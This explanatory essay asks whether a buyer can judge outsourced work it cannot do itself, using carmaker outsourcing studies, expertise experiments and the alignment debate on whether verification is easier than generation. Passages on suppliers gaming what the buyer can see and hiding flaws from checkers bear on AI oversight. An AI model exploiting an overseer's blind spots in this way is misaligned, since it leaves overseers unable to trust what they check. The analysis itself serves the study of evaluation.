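# Whether a firm can judge work it can no longer perform itself

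## What has to be judged when work is handed over?

Outsourcing means paying another organisation for work that a firm might otherwise do itself, and manufacturers rely on it heavily. In *Knowledge Partitioning in the Inter-Firm Division of Labor*, a study of Japanese carmakers, Takeishi puts the number of components in a typical passenger car at more than 30,000, and outside suppliers play a large part in developing them. The buyer still decides what to order, whom to order it from, and whether to accept what arrives.

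People disagree about how much expertise those decisions take. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) calls the claim that evaluation is easier than generation a very general principle, and gives it as one reason to expect that people can keep AI systems working as intended. Others point to firms such as Fiat. In *Organizing new product development*, Becker and Zirpoli (2003) found that outsourcing cut the carmaker's costs in the short term but hollowed out its knowledge in the long term.

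### Five judgements

To speak of "judging" the work runs together several decisions, and a firm can be good at one of them and bad at another.

The buyer must first judge what to ask for. It writes a specification, which states what the work must achieve precisely enough to build to and check against. In *Is the Make-Buy Decision Process a Core Competence?*, Fine and Whitney (1996) argue that the most difficult part of design is relating the customer's needs to very small details of the product. If they are right, a firm that outsources design but still writes the specification has kept much of the hardest part. Tighter tolerances usually raise the cost of a part, so someone has to decide how much accuracy is worth paying for. Fine and Whitney describe a buyer of machine tools that demanded "impossible" accuracy because it believed this would bring the best quality, even if no supplier attained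 it. They attribute this to huge financial resources, limited engineering skill, or both.

The buyer then has to decide who is competent, usually before any of the work exists. Palm and Whitney (2010), in *Improving Outcomes in Outsourced Product Development*, cite a study by Roy and Potter of small and medium-sized British manufacturers that had hired design consultants. Several of these firms complained that they had briefed a senior consultant, who then passed the job to an inexperienced junior. They may have judged the consultancy correctly and still been wrong about who would do the work. Choosing the best bid is a separate judgment, because two competent suppliers can offer different designs at different prices and the buyer has only written proposals to compare. Fine and Whitney left the question of how firms compare such bids to further research.

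Once the work arrives, the buyer checks it against the specification. Engineers call this verification and distinguish it from validation, which checks whether the product does what its users needed. According to NASA's handbook for systems engineers, verifying a product means proving by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration that it meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. Validating it means showing that it serves its purpose when typical users use it under realistic conditions. NASA verifies the products it buys as well as those it builds. Choosing the verification method requires engineering judgement, so a buyer cannot reduce the check to ticking off a list.

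When a product passes verification but fails validation, the fault lies in the specification, and checking the product against it more carefully will not reveal the problem. In Roy and Potter's study, no project that began with a poor design brief ended profitably for the client. Requirements also change during the work. Palm and Whitney describe clients who see a competitor's new product and decide they want a copy. Failures of verification are harder to count. In a trade survey that Palm and Whitney cite, 21% of managers who outsourced electronics design had received a project that failed to meet requirements, but that figure includes only failures the buyer noticed.

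### Nine buying skills

Fine and Whitney arranged what a buyer may be able to do in a list of nine skills, running from those that need the least in-house knowledge to those that need the most:

1. identify qualified bidders
2. write a competent specification
3. evaluate bids
4. verify that the item meets the specification
5. improve a bid
6. help the supplier technically
7. help the supplier operationally
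8. improve the item after receipt
9. make the item in-house

In the tasks up to and including verification, the buyer is judging other people's work. Improving a bid takes more than judgment, because the buyer has to think of a better answer than the bidder's. Helping a supplier requires some understanding of its design or factory, and a firm that improves the item after receiving it is doing part of the engineering itself. The list also distinguishes firms that buy capacity, because they could make the item themselves, from firms that buy knowledge because they could not.

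No entry covers discovering that the specification was wrong. Fine and Whitney presumably treat this as part of writing a competent specification, since their account of design starts from the customer's needs. The gap is still awkward, because a firm could verify every delivery faultlessly and keep ordering the wrong thing.

They argue that a buyer must at least keep the ability to write a competent specification, find or develop a competent supplier, and check that the supplier has met the specification. They later reduce this to two abilities, specifying the item and making sure that the specification is met. They reason that product development repeats the same few steps. Engineers break a product into subsystems, state what each must do, find someone to provide it and check the result, then do the same one level down until they reach single parts. These steps require the same skills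 whether the provider is a colleague or another company, so a firm that lost those skills would have trouble developing any product, whether bought or made in-house.

Fine and Whitney say the crucial question is which other in-house capabilities the minimum depends on. If a firm can write a good specification for a part only because its engineers also make parts of that kind, then the minimum includes the ninth skill, and a firm that stops making the part will in time lose the ability to buy it well. If a general skill at dividing up products and stating requirements is enough, the firm can give up a great deal of its own production. They also raise a related question, "If you get off the bus, can you ever get back on?", about whether a firm that gives up too much can regain what it lost.

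Fine and Whitney lean towards the general skill, which they call system engineering, but some of what they heard in interviews supports the other answer. They report that companies that build their own manufacturing equipment are also better at buying it, because they can specify their needs competently and evaluate suppliers on capability and price. This evidence is only suggestive, since companies that build equipment may simply employ more and better engineers, and that may be what makes them good buyers. Fine and Whitney describe their views as somewhat speculative and drawn from anecdotal observations.

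Fine and Whitney's most concrete example is the Kittyhawk, a small disk drive that Hewlett-Packard developed with suppliers in the early 1990s. The company had decided it could not afford to keep up with every element of disk-drive technology. It set the requirements for size, storage capacity and power consumption, wrote the operating software, and designed the system that controlled reading and writing. It contracted out the design of the motor, platters, heads, suspension arms and chips, and Citizen Watch manufactured the drive. Insiders thought the arrangement was safe because Hewlett-Packard's skill was in predicting what the market would want in two years and turning that into engineering specifications. Fine and Whitney were less sure, and asked who really had the knowledge to design the drive and which kinds of knowledge the company could safely let decline.

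### Two customers for one half shaft

In a front-wheel-drive car, half shafts connect the transmission to the wheels. They are highly stressed, and a failure is dangerous. They contain precisely made constant-velocity joints, which keep the rotation smooth as the wheel steers and moves up and down. Fine and Whitney spoke to a design engineer at a large American carmaker that made half shafts for its own cars and sold them to two competitors, one American and one Japanese.

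The American customer gave basic requirements, such as the torque the shaft had to carry and its mechanical interfaces with the rest of the car. The Japanese customer gave these too, along with a highly detailed set of tests for the design to pass. It would never have told the supplier how to design the joints. But when a design failed a test, the customer's engineers became very "helpful", and in the supplier's words, "They will lead us to find the answer they already know is right." The supplier's engineer explained that they knew the answer because they made similar shafts themselves.

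Both customers met the minimum, loosely read, because each had a specification and could check a shaft against it. But the Japanese customer could find more faults while the supplier was still working on the design. A shaft that carries the torque and bolts on properly meets basic requirements like the American customer's, whatever else is wrong with it, and the buyer may discover any other fault only in the finished car. The Japanese customer presumably also knew from its own production that a shaft could pass the tests, an advantage that the machine-tool buyer with the impossible tolerances lacked.

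The example is limited evidence because it comes from a single engineer who admired the Japanese customer, and Fine and Whitney do not report whether that customer ended up with better shafts. It also combines the ability to test shafts with the ability to lead a supplier to the right answer, and a firm could have one without the other. A firm without its own production line might assemble a good set of tests, for instance from records of shafts that broke in use. It is harder to imagine a firm leading a supplier to an answer that it has never had to find itself.

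### Parts, and how they fit together

The Japanese customer's advantage could have come from knowing about shafts or from knowing about cars. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) calls these two kinds of knowledge component knowledge and architectural knowledge, and uses a room fan as an example. Component knowledge covers how one part works, what it costs and how it is made. In the fan, this includes how an electric motor delivers power to the blade. Architectural knowledge covers how the parts fit together and affect one another in the whole product. In the fan, this includes how the motor's size and the blade's dimensions affect the amount of air that moves. The inclusion of cost and manufacture in component knowledge comes from Takeishi, who surveyed suppliers on 18 things that a carmaker's engineers might know about a part and found that the answers fell into much the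 same two groups.

A specification for a shaft can draw on knowledge of both the shaft and the rest of the car. Whitney (2004), in *Is The Make/Buy Decision a Core Competence?*, a lecture that returns to the 1996 argument, notes that Toyota's specification for a bought-in drive shaft contains a vibration requirement. How much the car shakes and how much noise it makes depend on the shaft together with the engine and its mounts, the transmission, the suspension, the brakes, and the wheels and tyres. Someone who knew everything about shafts could measure the vibration of this one, but would also need to know what the other parts contribute to say how much is acceptable.

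Some products demand less of this knowledge than others. In a modular product, the parts meet at fixed, simple interfaces, so a firm can change one without redesigning the rest. In an integral product, the parts affect one another so strongly that engineers must design them together. Ulrich (1995), in *The role of product architecture in the manufacturing firm*, illustrated the contrast with two cargo trailers. The modular trailer has a separate part for each function, with a box to keep the weather off the cargo, a bed to support the load and springs to hold up the structure. In the integral trailer, slots cut into the body leave strips of material that flex as springs, so a change to the body can also change the suspension. A buyer could order the modular trailer's springs from a specialist and test them alone, but could not do this with springs that are part of the body. Most products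 lie between the two, and Takeishi places cars towards the integral end. Fine and Whitney think the worst item to outsource is an integral one that the buyer does not know how to make, because the buyer understands neither what it is buying nor how to integrate it.

Much of the evidence from carmakers concerns black-box sourcing, in which the buyer sets requirements and the supplier does the detailed design, as with the Japanese customer's half shaft. Clark (1989), in *Project Scope and Project Performance*, compared 29 projects that brought new cars to market between 1980 and 1987. Black-box parts made up 62% of procurement costs in the Japanese projects, 39% in the European ones and 16% in the American ones. The American carmakers did all the engineering themselves for parts that made up 81% of their procurement costs. A carmaker can check a part it has drawn against its own drawing, but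 for a black-box part it has only the requirements, the tests and whatever its engineers know. Fine and Whitney, citing research by Takahiro Fujimoto, mention several cases in which Toyota took 20 years to develop the supplier of a single item to the point where most purchases of that item were black-box.

Japanese suppliers were less likely than American ones to complain that their customers lacked technical knowledge, although the figures above might suggest that Japanese carmakers knew the least about their parts. Takeishi, who distinguishes who does a task from who has the knowledge for it, cites a 1995 survey in which about 22% of American subsystem suppliers made this complaint, compared with about 9% of Japanese suppliers and about 5% of Toyota's. Suppliers in the two countries may differ in how freely they complain about a customer, and complaints are a crude measure of what engineers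 know. Still, the gap is hard to explain if a firm loses its understanding of a part as soon as someone else designs it.

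## Why might judging take less skill than doing?

A buyer may be able to manage with less expertise than its suppliers because, for many problems, finding an answer takes far more work than checking someone else's. In this debate, generation means producing a solution, and verification means checking whether a proposed solution is right. Engineers use "verification" more narrowly and treat validation as separate.

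### Factoring and the class NP

Factoring shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes, which can be found by dividing it by each prime in turn. The first 23 primes, from 2 to 83, all fail, and the 24th, 89, works. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. Adding two digits to the number makes this kind of search about ten times as long, while the multiplication hardly gets longer. Better methods of factoring exist, but they also become impractical as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes, which is practically impossible to factor even though checking the answer takes a split second.

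Computer scientists call the class of problems that allow this kind of check NP. Roughly, these are the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. For example, the answer to "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is yes, and the proof is the number 89.

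The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time without being given a proof. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the proof and work out the answer itself. Similarly, a carmaker that still designs gearboxes can check a supplier's gearbox by working through the design problem itself, but once it has stopped designing them, it needs evidence that it can follow.

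Most experts believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If it is true, some problems have answers that can be checked quickly but that no method, however clever, can always find quickly. But many problems in NP are also in P, and for those the gap between checking and finding can be small or absent. Checking a sum, for example, can mean adding it up again. P ≠ NP would not by itself prove that factoring is hard. The conjecture concerns the worst cases of a problem as the inputs grow without limit, so it implies nothing about the particular gearbox a buyer has to judge. It also concerns the number of computing steps, while a buyer who cannot judge a supplier's drawing usually lacks knowledge rather than computing time.

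The definition of NP is also lopsided, because it guarantees a short proof for every "yes" but not for every "no". As Cook's post puts it, someone who has found no solution still has to ask whether they have looked hard enough. Some problems allow a proof in both directions. In linear programming, for instance, a powerful computer can find the best solution and produce a certificate, checkable on a phone, that no better one exists. A critic can prove that a design has a serious fault by pointing to it, but a buyer often wants to know that it has none, and for most products nobody can certify that.

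### What buyers do every day

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Wentworth set out to refute the argument from NP. A commenter replied that most people believe judging is easier because of ordinary experience, not complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them even if they could never have written it.

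Someone who has no idea how to make a pepper grinder can tell whether it grinds pepper. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* mentions sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve and almost none to check. It also mentions the code behind a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, although a visitor can quickly see whether the site works.

A buyer also has advantages that a person checking a single answer lacks. It can compare several offers, and picking the better one is easier than saying how good each one is. It can reject an offer that it does not understand. It also does not have to find the best possible product, because most purchases need only leave the buyer better off than it would have been without them. A household that turns down an imperfect refrigerator, for example, can hardly ever build a better one itself.

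This is a strong argument, since the whole economy depends on people buying things they could not make, but it has a selection problem. People hand over the work they can most easily specify and check, so a survey of what they already buy will make checking look easier than it would be for the work they still do themselves.

### Work that is hard to check

Wentworth objects that the argument from NP assumes what it is supposed to show. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the most anyone can conclude, Wentworth writes, is that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". A firm deciding whether to outsource a part does not yet know whether it will be easy to check.

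His counterexample comes from programming. A program halts if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is easy, since a program that prints a word and stops will do, but no method of checking whether a program halts works for every program. Suppose a checker gave the right answer for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, and runs for ever if the answer is "halts" or stops if the answer is "runs for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so no such checker can exist.

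Several commenters thought this proved less than it seems to. No single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, but many individual programs are easy to check. For example, a program with no loops and no calls to itself must stop. The comparison is also uneven, because the writer can choose any program, while the checker has to deal with one that somebody else chose.

Outsourcing is uneven in the same way, though. A commenter on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) points out that producers can stay within the part of a field they understand well, while checkers may have to assess many kinds of strange inputs. An engineer who knows only steel can design a sound steel bracket but, if asked to approve suppliers' brackets, may receive one in carbon fibre. To that extent, judging can take more knowledge than doing, or at least broader knowledge.

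Another commenter on the halting example offered a simpler case, a number that is the product of exactly two primes. Making such a number takes one multiplication, but checking whether a given number qualifies may mean factoring it. A buyer who receives only 8,633 has to search for its factors, but has very little to do if the supplier also provides 89 and 97. The difficulty of checking a product therefore depends partly on what comes with it, and a buyer can ask for test results, calculations or, in mathematics and software, a proof that a computer can check.

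In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike accepts that judging is not always easier than doing. For example, signing one's name is much easier than telling whether a given scribble is one's own signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can check one but producing it takes a secret key. Leike argues that the exceptions matter only if they include the work people want to hand over, and he thinks academic research is not among them. This seems the right way to argue. Paper and digital signatures serve the same purpose, but mathematicians designed digital ones to be easy to check.

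### Sending the work back

The commenter who appealed to everyday experience also answered the halting example, arguing that a buyer can refuse the hard cases. Suppose someone orders a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but the buyer can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, a buyer who wants a program that halts can reject one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and ask the programmer to try again.

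Firms can write this kind of refusal into the specification. Most websites do not let users enter raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, because it is hard to tell whether a piece of it is harmless. They offer a simpler format that leaves much less room for harm. A buyer of parts could likewise insist on materials and methods that its engineers know how to test. It would lose any design that was better because it used unfamiliar materials or methods, and a firm that outsources to get knowledge it lacks is presumably hoping for some such designs.

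Refusal also depends on the buyer noticing when it cannot judge the work. A reviewer who cannot follow a piece of code will ask for an explanation or a simpler version, but one who follows it and misses a bug has no reason to ask. One commenter on the later post thought good reviewers rarely miss bugs this way, which may be true when the code comes from honest colleagues. A supplier with something to hide, however, would look for cases where the buyer is confident but wrong.

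In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the defender of checking granted that such a supplier has an advantage, because it can put all its effort into hiding one flaw while the buyer has to search everywhere. But confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. Programmers hold contests to write innocent-looking code with a hidden malicious function, and the defender had found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. On this view, a buyer with a capable and honest critic needs much less skill of its own. Another participant asked how far this goes, since a critic who finds one fault after another still can't assure the buyer that none is left.

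The disagreement is partly about how much assurance the buyer needs. One side argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects a reviewer to catch every error, and that if missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. The other side replied that if including an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Both seem right, which suggests that whether judging is easier than doing depends on how serious the consequences of missing a fault are.

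### Faults that nobody looks for

Wentworth's other objection is that buyers may not know what to look for. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says he expects that if he picked a random item in his house, such as his chair or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. He did not know about the flaw when he bought the item, so it did not affect his choice, and the manufacturer had no reason to spend money fixing it.

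When a reader asked about chairs, Wentworth described sitting at a desk with the screen slightly out of place. He adjusts his neck without noticing, and by the time it is sore, he has to work out why. He has a different problem with refrigerators, because he does not understand his own long-term values well enough to write a test that only the best one for him would pass. A firm with this second problem would fail to specify what it wanted.

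Wentworth presents all this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. According to Wentworth, Christiano thinks that checking is generally easy and that hidden flaws of this sort are the exception. One commenter replied that Christiano does not think verification is generally easy, and that he hires well because he knows how hard it is to tell whether someone is good at a job. Another objected that Wentworth had argued against the claim that verification is easy, rather than the claim that it is easier than generation. An unnoticed flaw in a refrigerator counts against the second claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would have been easier than noticing the flaw.

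Judging may take less skill than doing for every part a carmaker buys, and the carmaker may still be unable to tell whether its brakes are safe. Wentworth replied that even if most properties are easy to check, one is enough to defeat the whole arrangement if the system needs it to avoid disaster and the buyer cannot check for it. He was talking about AI, but the same reasoning applies to brakes, though not to products like pepper grinders, whose failure would not be disastrous.

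The two men had earlier argued about a product they could test. A portable air conditioner with one hose takes in air from the room, heats it and blows it out of the window, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A second hose lets the machine draw the air it heats from outdoors instead. Wentworth believed one-hose machines were so inefficient that buyers would reject them if they understood the problem. He fitted a second hose made of cardboard to his own machine and hung thermometers around the room (Wentworth, 2022, *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*).

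He had predicted that the second hose would increase the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature by at least 50%, and most likely by about 100%. Christiano had predicted 33–43%. The increase was 10% with the fan on low and 19% with it on high, less than either had predicted.

Wentworth then found that the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoors even with the machine off, probably because of cooler rooms next door, so most of the difference he had been measuring had little to do with the machine. He compared the room's temperature in each test with its temperature when the machine was off. On high fan, one hose had cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, roughly the factor of two he had expected. He told readers to be suspicious of this second analysis because he had not planned it in advance.

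A second hose would add at most $20 to an air conditioner costing $300–500, and Wentworth concluded that buyers were missing an obvious improvement. A commenter who had developed consumer products disagreed, saying that engineers have to consider things an outsider does not see, such as what fits in a truck and what shoppers will pay. Manufacturers already sell two-hose models to people who want them, and the one-hose model had cooled the room to about 66°F, which is what its owner needed.

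The air conditioner episode is evidence of how hard it is to devise a good test, a lesson Wentworth drew himself. He knew exactly which flaw he was looking for in a fairly simple product, and Christiano made a prediction about the same measurement, yet the measurement mostly missed the flaw. A firm checking a supplier's work also has to choose its tests, often without knowing which flaws to expect. The episode cannot show how common hidden flaws are, since it involved one air conditioner, which Wentworth picked because he already suspected it.

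Flaws that a test misses do not always come to light later. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* lists zeppelins, supersonic airliners and hydrogenated vegetable oil among the ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them, and says that the problems sometimes took decades to appear. Even an obvious failure may teach the buyer little. Wentworth imagines 100 workers making an expensive product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake. When it fails, a worker may still not know whose mistake caused it, because finding out would be a large project of its own.

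### Picking the best of ten

One commenter traced the dispute to a stronger claim, that evaluating work is no easier than generating it unless the evaluator is nearly perfect. A short calculation shows where that claim is false and where it is closer to true.

Suppose ten suppliers each offer a design. Their true quality follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The buyer cannot see true quality, but it rates each design on the same scale. The ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, so r = 1 is perfect judgement and r = 0 is guesswork. The buyer picks the design with the highest rating.

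The highest of ten draws from this distribution averages about 1.54, so that is the average rating of the winner. A design with a rating of *x* has an expected true quality of r × *x*, because only part of a high rating reflects quality and the rest is luck. The winner's expected quality is therefore

1.54 × r standard deviations above the average design.

With r = 0.9, the buyer gains about 1.4 standard deviations, equivalent to getting a design better than about 92% of all designs. With r = 0.3, which is poor judgement, the buyer still gains about 0.46 standard deviations, equivalent to a design better than about 68%. The buyer can therefore do better than chance without near-perfect judgement or any ability to design.

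The poor judge can't easily close the remaining gap by inviting more bids. Going from ten bids to a hundred raises its gain only to about 0.75, and it would need several hundred thousand to match what the good judge gets from ten. It also runs a greater risk, ending up with a worse-than-average design in nearly a third of cases, compared with fewer than 2% for the good judge. Poor judgement may be good enough for a firm that wants a reasonable design at a reasonable price, but not for one choosing safety-critical parts such as brakes.

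The calculation assumes that the buyer's mistakes are accidental and that suppliers do not adjust their designs to the way the buyer rates them. Suppose a design's quality is the sum of two parts, one that the buyer can see and one that it cannot. For a half shaft, these might be the torque it carries and how long its joints last. The two parts vary independently, each with a standard deviation of one point, and the buyer rates designs only on the visible part. The ratings then have a correlation of about 0.71 with total quality. The top-rated design of ten is on average 1.54 points better than an average design, and all of that gain comes from the visible part.

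If the suppliers learn what the buyer looks at, each of them moves effort from the hidden part to the visible one, gaining one visible point and losing two hidden points. Every design is then one point worse overall, and the buyer's pick is only 0.54 points better than an average design was before. If each supplier instead gains two visible points and loses four hidden ones, the pick is 0.46 points *worse* than that earlier average, so the buyer would have done better to choose at random before the suppliers adapted.

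The buyer would see no sign of the problem in the ratings, because they have gone up. Nor would the buyer find it by later measuring its own accuracy. Every supplier made the same change, so the ten designs keep their order and the correlation is still 0.71. If some suppliers go further than others, the result is even worse, because the highest rating tends to go to a supplier that has neglected the hidden part. Once suppliers differ enough in how far they go, the correlation turns negative and the buyer would do better to choose at random.

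This can happen even when suppliers are honest. If a customer can see only torque, a supplier that keeps paying for durable joints will charge more or score lower than its rivals and lose the order. Wentworth explains the flaws in his household goods this way. A buyer can resist this by testing more of what matters, as the Japanese half-shaft customer did with its detailed list of tests, because each good test reveals something that was hidden. Measuring what the buyer can already see more accurately does not help.

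### When the claim holds

Judging takes less skill than doing when the buyer knows which properties matter and can either test for them or make the supplier provide evidence that is easier to check than the work was to do. The buyer must also recognise when it does not understand a delivery, and be able to refuse it. Refusing may be difficult for a firm with only one possible supplier and a launch date to meet. Poor judgement is enough if the faults it misses are accidental and the buyer can tolerate some of them. If suppliers compete on what the buyer can see, hidden faults must emerge early and clearly enough for the supplier to lose its next order.

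A sudoku meets these conditions for anyone who knows the rules, but a half shaft does so only for a customer that knows what to test.

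## Must a judge have done the work, and keep doing it?

The engineers who led their supplier to the right half shaft made half shafts themselves, and the supplier thought this was how they knew the answer. They might also have learned it by talking to people who made half shafts, or remembered it from an earlier job. Researchers have looked into both possibilities by testing individuals who had only talked about a kind of work or watched it, and others who had once done it and then stopped.

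### A sociologist among physicists

In 1972 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could hold his own when they talked physics over lunch.

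Collins called this ability interactional expertise. It is a command of a field's language and reasoning, gained by talking with practitioners without doing their work. Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that someone with it can understand a practice as well as practitioners do "when it comes to making technical judgements". They think that managers of technical projects depend on it and that peer review would be impossible without it. If they are right, an engineer who has never designed a gearbox could learn to judge one by spending enough time with people who design them.

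Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two tests of the idea on himself. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a second physicist in the field. Nine other physicists, knowing that one set of answers came from Collins, read both sets and tried to identify his. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

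The organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of style, and nobody asked personal questions such as who had supervised the physicist's doctorate. These limits restricted the test to understanding, but they also removed some of what an engineer checks in a design.

By 2015 Collins was going to about one physics meeting a year, and he set up a second test to see whether his expertise had faded. A physicist wrote eight new questions, such as how a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies would change with ten times the laser power. Collins answered them, along with three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers scored the shuffled answers from one to four points each, so a perfect total was 32.

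| Who marked | Gravitational-wave physicists' answers | Astronomers' answers | Social scientists' answers | Collins's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Two physicists from other fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

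The specialists rated Collins almost as highly as their colleagues. The markers' ability to tell good answers from weaker ones matters more to a buyer. The specialists scored their colleagues' answers 8 points above the astronomers', and Collins scored the specialists' answers 10 points above. The social scientists who did not know his work scored everyone about the same.

The two physicists from other fields disagreed. One marked nearly at random, so a career in physics was not enough to judge these answers. The other gave the specialists 25 and everyone else, including Collins, 18 or 19. Collins was puzzled and wondered whether his style had given him away. This physicist may instead have noticed a weakness that the specialists had missed. There were too few markers to know, and Collins had invented the idea, organised the test and been its main subject.

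### Judgement that goes out of date

Collins also made a mistake as a judge in the second test. One question was about which sources of noise a detector would avoid if it were underground, and Collins thought the physicists had all got it wrong. He believed the main problem was wind, which changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the detector's mirrors. Physicists had thought so too ten years earlier, but they had since found that this effect was small and that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more.

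Collins had felt sure of his answer and discovered the change only after many inquiries about his own low marks. A buyer whose engineers stop meeting practitioners could reject good designs in the same way, or accept designs that everyone in the field now knows to be poor.

Collins thinks he could have fixed gaps like this one with a short conversation. His knowledge of whom to believe would have been harder to fix. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that only he had read it. They had ignored it because Weber's reputation had fallen so low, although to outsiders it looked like a possible Nobel-winning discovery.

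When a real signal appeared in September 2015, Collins saved 104 of the physicists' emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he roughly knew 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He often could not tell how seriously to take a message because he did not know who had written it or why. Choosing between suppliers requires much the same knowledge, which Collins says takes years to acquire.

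### Talking like an expert and catching a bad design

Collins's tests show that he could give answers that specialists accepted and could recognise such answers from other people. An engineer who reviews a supplier's drawing has a harder job, because a physicist chose the questions in the tests, while the engineer has to work out what to ask. The fault may also be one that the supplier has not thought of, and someone who has learned a field entirely from what practitioners say will tend to share their mistakes.

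Collins and Evans distinguish understanding a practice from being able to do it. They also warn that a clear explanation of science can leave readers feeling that they understand it when they do not. A supplier's good presentation could mislead a buyer in the same way.

In 2000 Collins came closer to reviewing a design when he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project building gravitational-wave detectors with arms 4 kilometres long. Collins said the project needed more basic research on noise before it could build the big detectors with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the required level. The big detectors had to match that level over arms a hundred times longer, and the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity needed.

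This looked decisive, but Collins asked how the prototype had been set up. It had run without power recycling, which the full-size machine would need to increase the light in the detector. Collins then asked whether some noise might depend on the set-up. Barish said "Of course", but argued that such noise would be a hard, boring engineering problem and not a fundamental obstacle.

Collins had found a real gap in an expert's argument without ever having built a detector. But he was drawing on the objections of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, so it is hard to say how much of the criticism was his own. The exchange is better evidence that an outsider can understand and press a practitioner's objection than that an outsider can find one. Understanding an objection is still very useful to a buyer with access to a frank critic.

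Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself and ended up in another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

Rodrigo Ribeiro found that people more deeply immersed in practical work tended to understand it better. Collins and Evans answer that such people also hear more talk about it, so the practice itself may not be the cause. That is a fair reply, but Collins spent years around physicists at work, so by the same reasoning his success does not show that conversation alone would have been enough.

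### Free throws and balance beams

Sport makes it easier to separate doing from watching. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues tested ten professional players, ten "expert watchers" and ten students who had never played. The watchers were five coaches and five sports journalists, who watched basketball for about as many hours a week as the players trained.

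Everyone watched films of free throws that stopped at one of ten points and answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The earliest stop came after 0.43 seconds and the latest after 1.62 seconds, when the ball was close to the basket. The ball left the thrower's hand at 0.78 seconds, so anyone who answered before then had to judge from the thrower's body.

The players were right on 66.7% of the clips, the coaches and journalists on 43.8%, and the novices, who were students, on 40.4%. Despite their years of watching, the coaches and journalists were not significantly more accurate than the novices. Those years may have made them bolder, since they said "I don't know" less often than the novices did. They also gave a wrong answer on 16.9% of clips, compared with 10.2% for the novices and 3.8% for the players.

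Excluding "I don't know" answers, the players were right about 95% of the time, the novices about 80% and the watchers about 72%. The difference in errors between watchers and novices fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, buyers who have seen a great deal of a product but never made one would be less likely to admit that they cannot judge it.

To look for a mechanism, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement while people watched the films, and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. At the moment the ball left the thrower's hand, the players' hand muscle responded more strongly to shots that were going to miss. The watchers' and novices' did not. By then, the angle of the thrower's little finger was the only measured difference between good and bad shots. Aglioti and colleagues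 think players read a throw by partly simulating it, and that people who have only watched cannot do this as finely.

But the coaches were former players who had stopped an average of 9.4 years earlier, and the results combine their scores with the journalists'. If the coaches did as badly as the journalists, the study is evidence that this kind of judgement fades when people stop playing. If the coaches did better, the journalists must have done worse than the combined average. The coaches and journalists were also about nine years older than the players.

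Later results are less favourable to players. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes. The college players predicted better than the other groups only once the ball was falling towards the basket, not while the thrower was still moving. Studies described in *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* found that players had an advantage only on shots that went in, and in one of them players did worse than novices at predicting their own misses. A similar weakness would be serious in an inspector, whose main job is to find faulty work.

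All these experiments measure how early someone can predict a result that everybody will see a second later. A buyer that can wait for a finished part and test it may not need this skill. The skill would help a buyer that wants to find problems while the supplier is still working, as the Japanese half-shaft customer did. The experiments also leave out most of what coaches judge, such as whom to pick and what to practise.

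In a video test that Alexandra Pizzera reported in 2012, 58 gymnastics judges rated 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves were more accurate than those who could not. Pizzera did not randomly assign judges to learn the skill, so the more accurate judges may also have differed in other ways, such as how long they had been in the sport.

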